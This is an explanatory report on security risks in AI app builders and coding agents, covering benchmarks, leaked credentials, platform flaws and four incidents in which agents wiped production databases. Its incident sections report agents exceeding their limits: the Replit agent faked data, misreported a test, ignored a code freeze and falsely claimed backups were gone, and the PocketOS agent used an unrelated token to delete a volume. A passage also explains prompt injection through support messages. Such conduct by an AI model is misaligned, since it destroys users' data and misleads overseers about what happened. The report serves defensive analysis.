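Even a modest risk per task becomes large when a user asks for many changes. If each task has an 11% chance of introducing a flaw, the rate for the production request, the chance that ten independent tasks all avoid one is 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%, which leaves a 69% chance of at least one flaw. In general, if each of *n* independent tasks has a risk *p*, the chance of at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the baseline rate of 25.7%, ten tasks would have a 95% chance of introducing at least one.

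These figures overstate the risk of ordinary work, because Deng and colleagues chose the 70 tasks from cases that had already gone wrong. Many requests, such as changing the colour of a button, give the agent little opportunity to create a security flaw. If, for illustration, each task had a 1% risk, the chance of at least one flaw would be about 10% after ten tasks and 63% after a hundred. A hundred requests is not unusual for an app that someone keeps improving, so the total risk can become substantial even if each task is fairly safe.

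The calculation also assumes that one task does not affect the next. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in the security of their existing code. In one experiment, agents wrote server code for web applications in a folder that already held other finished applications. Insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of results that both worked and were secure by 3.4% on average, compared with an empty folder. In another, agents filled gaps in large C and C++ programs, and the share of secure results was on average 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the program was unsafe than when it was safe. The agents in the second experiment included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

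App builders mostly produce web applications, so the smaller effect is the more relevant one. But it was measured with neighbouring applications that the agent did not need for its task. Within a single app, the agent is likely to look at the existing pages before it adds another, which is closer to the second experiment. Agents also wrote safer code next to secure applications than in an empty folder, so fixing an old flaw can prevent new ones.

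### Asking for secure code

The replay experiment tested single features, while *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) tested whole applications. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 built six applications twice each, including a blog, a shop and an administrator's dashboard. The two requests for each application were identical, except that one ended with a list of security requirements. The list was the same for all six applications and included storing passwords safely, keeping secrets out of the code, and checking each user's permission for each resource.

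Andročec then examined all 12 programs with automatic scanners and by hand. The versions built without the list had 51 confirmed problems, including two critical and eleven high-severity ones. Those built with it had 24, none of them critical or high-severity. One of the critical problems was in a task manager that signed its login tokens with a secret written in the code. Anyone who learned the secret could forge a token and take over any user's account.

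The total of 75 problems makes the applications look worse than they were, because 46 were of low severity and many concerned the hosting setup. Andročec deliberately kept that setup the same in both versions, so the hosting problems occur equally in both and cannot explain the difference of 27.

The study is small. Andročec generated each version only once, and the replay experiment showed how much the results of identical requests can vary. One person rated all the findings. Still, the version with the list had fewer problems in all six pairs, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if the list made no difference. The result is also easy to explain, because the list named many of the safeguards that Andročec later tested. The study does not show that the list would help with dangers it leaves out.

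Long requests gave the worst results in the replay experiment, but they added a different kind of detail. Deng and colleagues' detailed request specified how to build the feature, while Andročec's list specified what the result had to protect. A user who wants to write more than "ready for production" should therefore describe who may do what and leave the technical method to the agent.

Adding a single sentence that asks for secure code can help. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project and asked agents to rewrite it. They did this at three scales, from a single function to a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether the old attack still succeeded. When the request did not mention security, the best of six models, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both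 worked and was secure in 25.1% of the tasks. Wu and colleagues then repeated the test on four of the other models with the security sentence added.

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the models, the reminder raised the share of secure code by 15 to 21 percentage points and barely changed the share that worked. Those models could evidently write more secure code than they did without the reminder, but most of the results were still insecure. With the reminder, the three models produced working and secure code in about half of the tasks that involved memory errors or file handling, where the safeguard is a check that any careful program should include. They still almost always failed when the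 safeguard required deciding which data to withhold.

Without the reminder, only one of the six models' 144 attempts at tasks about information exposure succeeded. Flaws of this kind show private data to strangers. A general request for security does little to prevent them, because it doesn't specify what a clinic considers private. The manager has to state that patients may see only their own bookings and that only staff may see the reason for a visit.

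Several of the researchers in Wu and colleagues' study belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was one of the six evaluated and was also used to help write the tests. It ranked in the middle of the group, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. The researchers chose many of the scenarios for their difficulty, which lowers every model's score.

### Do newer models change the picture?

The longest series of comparable results comes from SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of real Python projects (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*). Human programmers had written each feature with a vulnerability that the project later fixed. The agent gets the project with the feature removed and has to write it again. One set of tests checks whether the new version works, and a hidden set checks whether it has the old vulnerability.

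In the original experiments, a coding agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, wrote working code for 57% of the features, and code that was also secure for only 11.8%. Telling the agent which type of vulnerability to avoid raised that to 15.1%. Models from that year also did poorly on *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructed 105 situations in which programmers had introduced memory errors into C and C++ projects. The best agent produced correct and secure code in 23.8% of them.

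Endor Labs, a company that sells code security tools, keeps a leaderboard based on SusVibes. In March 2026, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 wrote working code for 78.2% of the features and working, secure code for 10.6%. Six months later, those figures were 87.2% and 37.4% for Claude Code with Fable 5.1, according to Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports 82.1% and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra.

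One of the features was an error log for Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices. The original code let anyone on the network read the log, which could contain sensitive data. Fable 5.1 examined how the program handled files, found that the way it served the log bypassed the login check, and put the log behind the login. No other combination of agent and model on the leaderboard had done so.

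Newer models write safer code, but passing the ordinary tests is still weak evidence of security. Of the 156 features that Fable 5.1 got working, 89 (57%) still had the vulnerability. The leaderboard's figures imply that the share was about 86% for Opus 4.6 in March. Endor Labs also helped the agents by telling them to follow security best practices, an instruction that many vibe coders don't give.

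*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that also tested 13 models, confirms that stronger models wrote safer code by default. Even so, on SusVibes, the leading models of October 2026 had pass rates 38 to 44 percentage points lower on the security tests than on the functional tests. The same models did better on BaxBench, in which a model writes the complete server side of an application from a description. The leading commercial models produced working code that withstood the benchmark's attacks in 56% to 59% of cases. Although the applications are small, this task is closer to what an app builder does than repairing a gap in an old project.

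Memorisation can inflate the scores, because the projects are public and a model may have seen the repaired code during training. Endor Labs removes successes that show signs of this, which lowered Fable 5.1's secure rate from 41.3% to 37.4% and that of the earlier Claude Opus 5 from 46.4% to 32.4%. Without the correction, the older model would have scored higher. A model can also remember the vulnerable version. Wu and colleagues found that Fable 5 often reproduced a project's original code almost word for word, including the vulnerability. An app built from scratch has no original to copy, so this cause of failure may be less common there.

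The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.1% on the Endor Labs leaderboard and 46.2% in Wu and colleagues' test with the reminder, although it was told to write secure code in both. SusVibes deliberately includes only features that programmers first implemented insecurely, so their own first attempts would score 0% on security. Fable 5.1's score of 37.4% therefore doesn't mean that 63% of all the code it writes is insecure, or that people would do better.

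### What automatic checks find and miss

Some platforms' security scans have checked very little, though users who can't read code may hope the scans will catch whatever the agent gets wrong. Lovable's early scan checked whether database rules existed, but not whether they kept anyone out. Andročec's study shows what common scanning tools find in AI-built web applications, though it did not test the platforms' own scans.

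Static scanners read the code without running it and look for known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into a file. Dynamic scanners send requests to the running app and examine the responses. Static scanners alone found 28 of the 75 confirmed problems, dynamic scanners alone found 24, and manual testing alone found 11. More than one method found the other 12. A platform that ran only static scanners would have found 38 problems, about half, and one that ran only dynamic scanners would have found 33. The true shares are probably lower, because the total leaves out any problem that all three methods missed.

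The scanners were also least reliable on the most serious flaws. None of them demonstrated that an attacker could forge login tokens to get into any user's account. A closer test showed that their most severe alert, that a visitor could inject database commands, was false. A user with no technical knowledge who relied on the scans would have worried about the wrong problem.

Scanners are particularly poor at finding access control flaws because they lack information about what the owner intends. If a page shows a list of names to every visitor, a scanner cannot distinguish a staff directory from a list of patients. Andročec found such flaws by writing down what each user should be able to do and then trying to do more. A platform could automate part of this by asking the owner who may see each kind of data and then testing the app with an account for each type of user.

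AI agents can read code with more understanding than a pattern scanner, and Deng and colleagues' audit shows that they can perform well when given enough computing. The audit took about 39 minutes of computing time and 14 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, for each application. That much computing is easier to justify for an app that holds medical records than for a free app. The agents also raised many false alarms. After the researchers merged duplicates, later checks rejected 44% of the candidate flaws. A clinic manager who received the unchecked list could not tell which warnings to ignore.

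The timing of the agent's check may also matter. In the replay experiment, asking the agent to review its changes as part of the original request made almost no difference. When Sun and colleagues instead asked agents to look for vulnerabilities in their code after finishing it, the agents identified the one they had introduced in 69.9% of cases. This suggests that a separate review is worth requesting, though Sun and colleagues tested only code that they knew to be flawed, so the figure does not measure false alarms. A different model may be a better reviewer, since the models in Wu and colleagues' test often made different mistakes. At least one of the six models avoided the vulnerability in 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model.

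Finding a flaw does not guarantee a correct repair. *SecProbe* (2026) gave coding agents 353 tasks in which they had to find and fix vulnerabilities, and no combination of agent and model fully succeeded in more than 30% of them. Many failures were partial repairs that left some of the problem in place. A user who clicks "fix" and sees the warning disappear should run the check again, preferably with a different tool.

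### Checking what goes online

Some leaks come from how an application is packaged rather than from its logic. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code that included a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that helps developers trace errors back to the original code. This one contained the original code itself, about 512,000 lines. Xie attributes the leak to a packaging rule that failed to exclude the file. Reading the program's code would not have revealed the mistake, because the program worked as intended.

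Xie presents the leak as a failure of vibe coding. The evidence is that Claude Code's development lead had said the tool wrote all of his contributions. That makes it plausible that an agent also wrote the packaging rule but doesn't prove it, and people forgot to exclude files long before coding agents existed.

Xie's response was VibeGuard, which checks a package just before publication and blocks it if it breaks a set of rules. Its five scanners look for source maps, faulty packaging rules, secret keys, risky dependencies (code from other suppliers that the app relies on), and stray files such as private settings and logs. Checking this late makes sense because the build normally produces source maps, which are harmless on the developer's machine and become a leak only if they are included in the published package.

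In Xie's test, VibeGuard made the right decision on all eight projects, blocking the seven with problems and passing the clean one. It detected every planted type of problem and raised two false alarms. Xie treats the perfect detection rate as an upper limit because Xie created both the tool and the projects, and the planted problems were clear-cut and of the kinds VibeGuard was designed to find. One project imitated the Claude Code leak, which VibeGuard would have blocked.

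The gate covers only JavaScript and Python packages. It does not run the app, so it would pass a clinic app that shows every booking to every patient. It is also meant for developers who publish packages. Someone who uses an AI app builder never sees the packaging step, so the platform would have to run such a check for them.

### The missing comparison with human-written apps

None of these results shows whether AI-built apps are less secure than the apps people would otherwise have written. Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written applications. They found broken access control in 64% of their sample, and they cite a figure of 3.74% from OWASP, an organisation that publishes a standard ranking of web security risks. They warn against comparing the two figures directly. The gap can't be attributed to AI, because the figures come from different kinds of applications and different methods.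 Four AI audits followed by attacks on the live site will find far more flaws than a routine scan, whoever wrote the code.

Earlier studies that did compare people with and without AI disagree. Andročec summarises three from 2023. Perry and colleagues found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only a small effect in a C programming task. Asare and colleagues found that GitHub Copilot repeated known flaws roughly one time in three, but was not consistently worse than the programmers it was compared with. All three studies tested assistants that suggest pieces of code, so they are weak evidence about agents that build and publish a whole application.

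A fair test would give the same descriptions to professional developers, amateurs working without AI, and amateurs using an app builder. Auditors would then examine all the apps with the same methods, without knowing who had built each one. The comparison with amateurs working without AI matters as much as the comparison with professionals, because many people who use these platforms would not have hired a developer. The clinic's manager might have kept the bookings in a shared spreadsheet, which has its own security problems, or stayed with a paper diary, which can't be read over the internet.

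## What new risks come from connecting existing accounts and data?

Once an app's owner connects an existing account, a flaw in the app can expose years of email, a customer database or a payment account. Without such a connection, an app that starts empty can leak only what its users put into it. Lovable (2026) reported in August that its users had created more than a million connections to outside services.

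### What the user grants

A user connects an account by pasting in an API key or by signing in. Signing in usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets one service use a person's account on another without receiving the password. When the user clicks "allow", the outside service issues two tokens. The platform sends the access token with each request, and this token usually expires within an hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and the platform exchanges it for new access tokens, so the connection keeps working after the user has closed the browser.

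OAuth has no rule on when refresh tokens expire, according to *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration* (2025), a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body. Each provider therefore sets its own rule. Google's refresh tokens stop working after six months without use, or when the user revokes them, according to *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), a blog post by the software company Unified.to. An app that checks a mailbox every morning never reaches the six-month limit. A pasted API key normally works until someone cancels it.

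Lovable encrypts most of these credentials and keeps them on its own servers. The app sends its request to a gateway, which adds the credential and passes the request on, so a copy of the app's code doesn't contain the mailbox token. Some connectors bypass the gateway, and their secrets can be visible inside the project. Lovable removes a credential as soon as someone deletes the connection, but it doesn't automatically delete unused connections.

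The credential's permissions depend on the account and how the user connects it. The table draws on Supabase's *API keys*, Lovable's *Connect to Supabase*, Replit's *Connectors* and Stripe's *Restricted API keys*.

| Account | How the user connects it | What the platform or app can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Company database | Pastes in a Supabase secret key | Read and change all the data in that database project |
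| Cloud account | An administrator links the company's Supabase organisation to Lovable | Let anyone who can edit a Lovable project connect it to any database project in the organisation |
| Mailbox | Signs in to Gmail through Replit | Read, send and manage email, from any app the user builds on Replit |
| Payment account | Pastes in a Stripe secret key | Create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts |

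Stripe also offers restricted keys, which allow only the actions their owner selects, and recommends them especially for AI agents. But according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*, users can't give an OAuth app read-only access to source code.

Lovable's *App connectors* explains that in a standard connection, every visitor to the published app works with data from one shared account. If a manager connects a customer database with an administrator's login, only the app's code, which the agent wrote, prevents a visitor from seeing everything the administrator can see. Lovable also offers app user connectors, which have each visitor sign in with their own account. These work only while the visitor is using the app, unless an administrator turns on "offline access" for background tasks.

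While building an app, Lovable's agent can read from a connected service without asking. It needs approval to change anything, unless the user has clicked "Always allow". These approvals apply in the chat with the agent, but the published app uses the connection on its own.

### A sales dashboard with a master key

Suppose a sales manager wants a chart of monthly sales by region. The company keeps its customer database on Supabase, and the dashboard needs only this:

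```sql
select region, amount, closed_on from deals;
```

The manager asks a colleague for "the database key", receives a secret key and enters it in the app builder. The agent correctly stores the key in the server's private settings, and the chart appears.

| Table | What the dashboard needs | What the key permits |
|---|---|---|
| deals | Read three columns | Read, change and delete everything |
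| customers | Nothing | Read, change and delete everything |
| support_messages | Nothing | Read, change and delete everything |
| staff_accounts | Nothing | Read, change and delete everything |

Row-level security doesn't help, because Supabase never applies those rules to a secret key. Any limits the company has set on which employees can read which customer records therefore don't apply to the dashboard. A login that could only read the deals table would produce the same chart, so the manager can't tell from the chart that the dashboard has wider access.

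The extra access can do harm when something goes wrong. A stranger who obtains the key can copy the whole customer list as well as the sales figures, and an agent trying to fix an error can delete tables unrelated to the chart. If the colleague handed over a key that the company's online shop also uses, cancelling it will stop the shop until someone installs a new one. Supabase recommends a separate secret key for each part of a system so that its owner can replace one without disturbing the others.

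### Secrets in browser code, repositories and chats

The agent could instead have put the key in the browser code, where any visitor can find it. RedHunt Labs' *Echoes of AI Exposure* reports a scan of about 130,000 websites built on 13 platforms. The firm, which sells monitoring for such leaks, found at least one secret on about one in five of them.

That share probably overstates how common dangerous leaks are. RedHunt Labs searched for text that resembled a key, which doesn't show what the key can do. The results include more than 16,000 credentials for Firebase, Google's app-hosting and database service, and more than 3,000 for Supabase. The firm describes these as keys to the apps' databases, but both services also issue public keys that belong in browser code.

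Escape's *Methodology* describes a smaller study with stricter checks. The company, which also sells security scanners, examined 5,600 apps, discarded values that could not work as credentials, and tested some of the rest with harmless requests. It found more than 400 exposed secrets, about one for every 14 apps. Some were Supabase keys with full access to the database, like the one in the sales example. Most of the apps were built on Lovable, and many came from public launch directories, so the rate may not hold for other platforms or private apps.

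Supabase rejects browser requests that use its newer secret keys. If an agent puts one of these keys in browser code, the feature fails in the preview, so the user may notice the mistake. But a stranger can still copy the key and use it outside a browser.

Secrets also end up in code repositories. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. Commits made with Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, compared with 1.5% for all public commits. Claude Code may not have caused the difference, since people may use it more for new projects that connect to many services and so have more secrets to leak. GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, cautions that developers decide what to accept and publish.

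GitGuardian also reports that the number of new secrets rose 34% in a year. But public commits rose 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how agents handle credentials, warns that GitGuardian's counts depend on what the detectors recognise and how the firm treats duplicates, and that a detected secret may no longer work.

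Many leaked keys still work years later. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% were still active in January 2026. Deleting a key from the code doesn't cancel it, and the owner may not know that it leaked.

Chat histories can also contain secrets. Lovable and Replit provide a separate form for keys, but a user stuck on an error can easily paste one into the conversation. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code, from April 2023 to May 2024, and found keys or other secrets in some of the users' messages. This may be more common on app builders, because an app feature often needs a key to work, whereas ChatGPT users could get code without connecting anything.

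### Instructions hidden in connected data

A language model receives both its user's request and the data it is working on as text, and it cannot always tell the two apart. If a customer's message contains wording that looks like an instruction, the agent may follow it. Deliberately writing text to make an agent do this is called prompt injection.

In the sales example, the database contains support messages, which anyone can send to the company. If the manager asks the agent to summarise recent complaints, the agent reads text from strangers while it has access to every customer record. If it is also connected to the manager's mailbox, it can email those records out. A stranger could therefore try to steal them by putting instructions to the agent in a support message, without needing a password or a flaw in the app's code.

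The damage depends largely on what the agent can do without asking. Lovable's approval step would show the manager an email before the agent sent it, unless the manager had chosen "Always allow". Lovable also fixes the address to which its gateway can send each credential, so a manipulated request can't deliver the credential to a stranger's server (Lovable, 2026). But the agent can still misuse the credential at the correct address, for example by changing records in the customer database.

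### Base44's login bypass

A user can avoid all of these mistakes and still lose data through a flaw in the platform. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in Base44 that let strangers into private apps.

Base44 let companies restrict an app to invited users, who had to log in through the company's own sign-on system. But anyone could use the platform's functions for registering an account and confirming its email address. These functions required only the app's ID, which was visible in the app's web address. Wiz registered an account for an app it didn't own, confirmed the email address and logged in.

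Wiz confirmed that the bypass worked on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots, knowledge bases and personnel tools containing personal data. The owners had chosen the right setting and could not have found the fault by checking their own apps' code.

Wiz reported the flaw on 9 July and had verified a repair by the next day. Customers didn't have to do anything. Base44's owner, Wix, said it had so far found no evidence of abuse. Wiz repeated that finding, but it came from Wix's own investigation.

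### The access flaw in Lovable

Lovable took much longer to act on a flaw in its own service. In April 2026 the security researcher @weezerOSINT wrote on X that anyone with a free Lovable account could read other customers' source code, database credentials, chat histories and customer data. Dharampal-Hornby (2026) reports in *Lovable denies mass data breach* that the researcher's screenshots appeared to confirm access to a project's chat history, which the researcher said included names, email addresses and dates of birth.

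The credentials made the flaw more serious. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* reports that the researcher found Supabase credentials in exposed source code. One affected project belonged to Connected Women in AI, a Danish nonprofit, and its exposed records included names, job titles and Stripe customer numbers.

The 48 days are counted from 3 March, when the researcher says the first report went to HackerOne, a company that receives vulnerability reports for Lovable. Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) dates the first report earlier, to 22 February, 57 days before the public disclosure on 20 April. It dates the start of the exposure to 3 February, 76 days before the disclosure.

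Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach" and that its documentation had not made clear what "public" meant. It then said that HackerOne had closed the reports because its staff thought the access was intended. Later the same day, it admitted that its initial response had not properly addressed the mistake.

Lovable gave a fuller explanation on 22 April. It had originally designed public projects so that anyone could read their code and chats, but removed that access during 2025. A server change in February 2026 accidentally restored it. HackerOne closed the reports because Lovable's outdated guidance still described the access as intended. Lovable says it repaired the flaw within two hours of the public report, and that private projects and its built-in database service were never affected.

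The two sides disagree about why some projects were protected. According to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*, the researcher tested two projects by the same developer and could open the older one but not the one created in April 2026. The researcher concluded that Lovable had fixed the flaw only for new projects. But Lovable had made new projects private by default in November 2025, which could explain the result even if the flaw hadn't been fixed. The test therefore doesn't show whether Lovable knew about the flaw in March.

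The number of affected projects is also unclear, since The Next Web refers to thousands but Lovable's statement gives no total. Free users' projects were originally public by default, and keeping one private required a paid plan, so many affected owners probably never chose to share their code. Lovable later made almost all public projects private, but owners whose code or chat contained a key still have to replace it.

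### Can a central platform repair flaws faster?

Wiz describes the arrangement behind the Base44 flaw as shared risk, because every app on a platform depends on the same login system. But the platform can also repair every app at once, as Base44 did in less than a day. If each customer had run a separate copy of the login system, each would have had to learn of the flaw and install an update, and some would never have done so. Such fixes can be slow, and most of the old secrets that GitGuardian retested were still active more than three years later.

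This argument is strong when the flaw is in the platform's own code and the company acts on the report. Lovable's central repair was also quick once it began, but the company says the reports had not reached its security team. Central control also let one faulty change in February reopen many customers' projects at the same time.

When a platform holds keys to outside accounts, securing the platform after a breach doesn't protect keys that someone has already copied, so the repair again depends partly on each customer replacing them. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and apps, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their apps. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* notes that the company advised affected users to replace their credentials.

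### Connections the employer doesn't know about

A company can replace a key only if it knows that an app builder has one. An employee can open a free account, connect a work mailbox and build a tool in an afternoon without telling anyone. On Lovable's Free and Pro plans, any editor in a workspace can create connections. Its Business and Enterprise plans let administrators decide who can create them, but those controls cover only the company's workspace.

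Red Access, a security firm, counted roughly 2,000 to 5,000 exposed apps with sensitive data, the closest thing to a measurement of this practice. Its chief executive, Dor Zvi, told Axios that people were using such apps in production on behalf of their companies "without getting any permission". One security company used such an app to track incidents at its own customers.

That count doesn't show how common unsanctioned use is. Red Access counted apps on the open web, so it missed every unsanctioned app behind a login, and some of the apps it found may have had a manager's approval. It's also unclear from an exposed app whether its data came through a connector or from an uploaded file. A better estimate would come from asking a representative sample of employees what they have connected, or from checking companies' records of which outside apps have access to their accounts.

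Companies can prevent some of these connections. For example, Google Workspace administrators can block outside apps such as Replit from connecting to employees' Gmail accounts. Such a block doesn't stop an employee from exporting the customer list as a spreadsheet and uploading it.

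## How do coding agents damage live databases?

Access that lets an agent change live data usually lets it delete that data too. In four well-documented cases between July 2025 and July 2026, a coding agent wiped a production database during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Such an accident typically takes five steps:

1. The agent meets an obstacle, such as an error message, or a request that leaves an important detail open.
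2. It treats the production system as a test copy, or doesn't check which one it is changing.
3. It holds or finds a credential that permits deletion.
4. The command takes effect at once, with no confirmation or waiting period.
5. The backups disappear along with the data.

Preventing any of the first four steps saves the data, and preventing the fifth makes the loss temporary. The step that would have been easiest to prevent differs from case to case.

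### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, tried out Replit and posted about it on X. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) follows his posts. On 18 July he complained that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and was misreporting a unit test, which is an automatic check of one part of a program. Then the agent deleted his production database. It held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025).

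Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which the agent was not to change anything in the live system. Software teams can enforce a freeze by locking the system that releases changes, but Lemkin's freeze was only text in the agent's instructions. He concluded in a post that users of such tools had no way to enforce one. On 20 July he reported that the agent had violated the freeze again seconds after that post.

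Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. There was therefore no barrier between development and production, though Replit says it has since added one. Why the agent deleted the data is much less certain. The public evidence is mainly the agent's messages, in which it said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

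In this case the backups survived, but the agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version and that rolling the database back to an earlier state was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. A user who believed the agent might have given up or built a new database over the old one.

Lemkin also found that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. He said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

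### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering. He described his accident in a newsletter post, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The accident involved Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records what it has built in a "state file" and uses that record to work out what to create or delete.

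On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that record of existing resources, Terraform began creating everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.

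While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, but he did not notice. The agent then wrote that it couldn't finish the cleanup with its current method, and that running `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler".

That command deletes whatever the state file lists. The file now listed the live course platform, so Terraform deleted its servers, its network and its database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and course results. Grigorev had seen the proposal and let it run because it seemed reasonable for Terraform to remove the duplicates it had created. He would have had to know which state file was in place to spot the danger.

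The deletion request also removed the automatic backups. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Short accounts of the accident leave out important parts. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) says that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data" but doesn't mention that he recovered it. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the agent deleted the live system only after the old file was restored.

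### PocketOS and the token for web domains

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its founder described in a post on X how the company lost its database (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The company was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6. Its hosting provider, Railway, gave its own account in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

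The agent was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files. It searched for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a request that contained this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The instruction identifies the volume only by a string of characters, which doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. This one belonged to production, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

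Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He says every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that this token covered the whole account, but that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

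A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion. Crane wanted a token that limited what a program could do, but Railway's tokens limit only where it can act. Railway offers finer permissions only through its sign-in system for outside apps.

The fourth step was also easy to prevent. When a person deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. The programming interface that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has since removed this inconsistency.

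At first the backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. His customers had people arriving to collect cars that Saturday and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway restored the data "apparently in full".

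The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, though sources differ on the date. Crane, writing on a Saturday, said it happened the previous afternoon, which he placed one day after 23 April. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

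### Prisma and the disposable database

In the July 2026 case, a developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's Supabase database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent did not run a command whose name suggested deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, which draws on the developer's Reddit post, dates the accident to 28 July.

The site used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. To plan a migration, Prisma 7 and earlier versions replayed all of a project's past migrations in a disposable second database called the shadow database. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, explains that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. This is harmless as long as the shadow database contains nothing of value.

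The agent ran a command that amounts to this, shortened here:

```
prisma migrate diff --shadow-database-url <production database>
```

The agent had entered the production database's address as the disposable one, so Prisma erased production and then rebuilt its structure from an outdated folder of migrations. The command sounds safe because "diff" is programmers' shorthand for a comparison.

Antipov reports that the reset affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, along with users and reviews. The tables for blog posts and API keys vanished because the outdated folder had never included them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

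The developer complained that all this happened within ten minutes of trying the agent. The details come from only one person's post, but they are consistent with Prisma's manual, which warned that using the same address for both databases "might delete all the data in your database".

### What an agent's confession is worth

After three of the four deletions, the agent produced an apology or an explanation that the press quoted widely. Crane presented his agent's answer as a confession that put it "on the record". In that answer, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken.

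A language model explains its actions the same way it writes any other text, by continuing the conversation. The conversation normally contains the commands the agent ran and their results, so the model can describe those correctly. It contains no separate record of why the model chose a command. If an angry user asks for the reason, the model writes a plausible one, and the user's question suggests that it should admit fault.

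Some statements in an agent's confession therefore deserve more trust than others. Crane could check "You never asked me to delete anything" against his own instructions. "I guessed" is a claim about the agent's reasoning, which the log of commands can't confirm. The Replit agent's statement that it panicked is even weaker evidence, because "panicked" describes a human emotion and doesn't explain how the software works.

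An agent's explanation may also be the only evidence of what it did. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on a Google forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes finding an empty Supabase database. The agent said it had been trying to reset an administrator's password. The user had no other explanation, so the command that emptied the database could have been something other than an attempted password reset.

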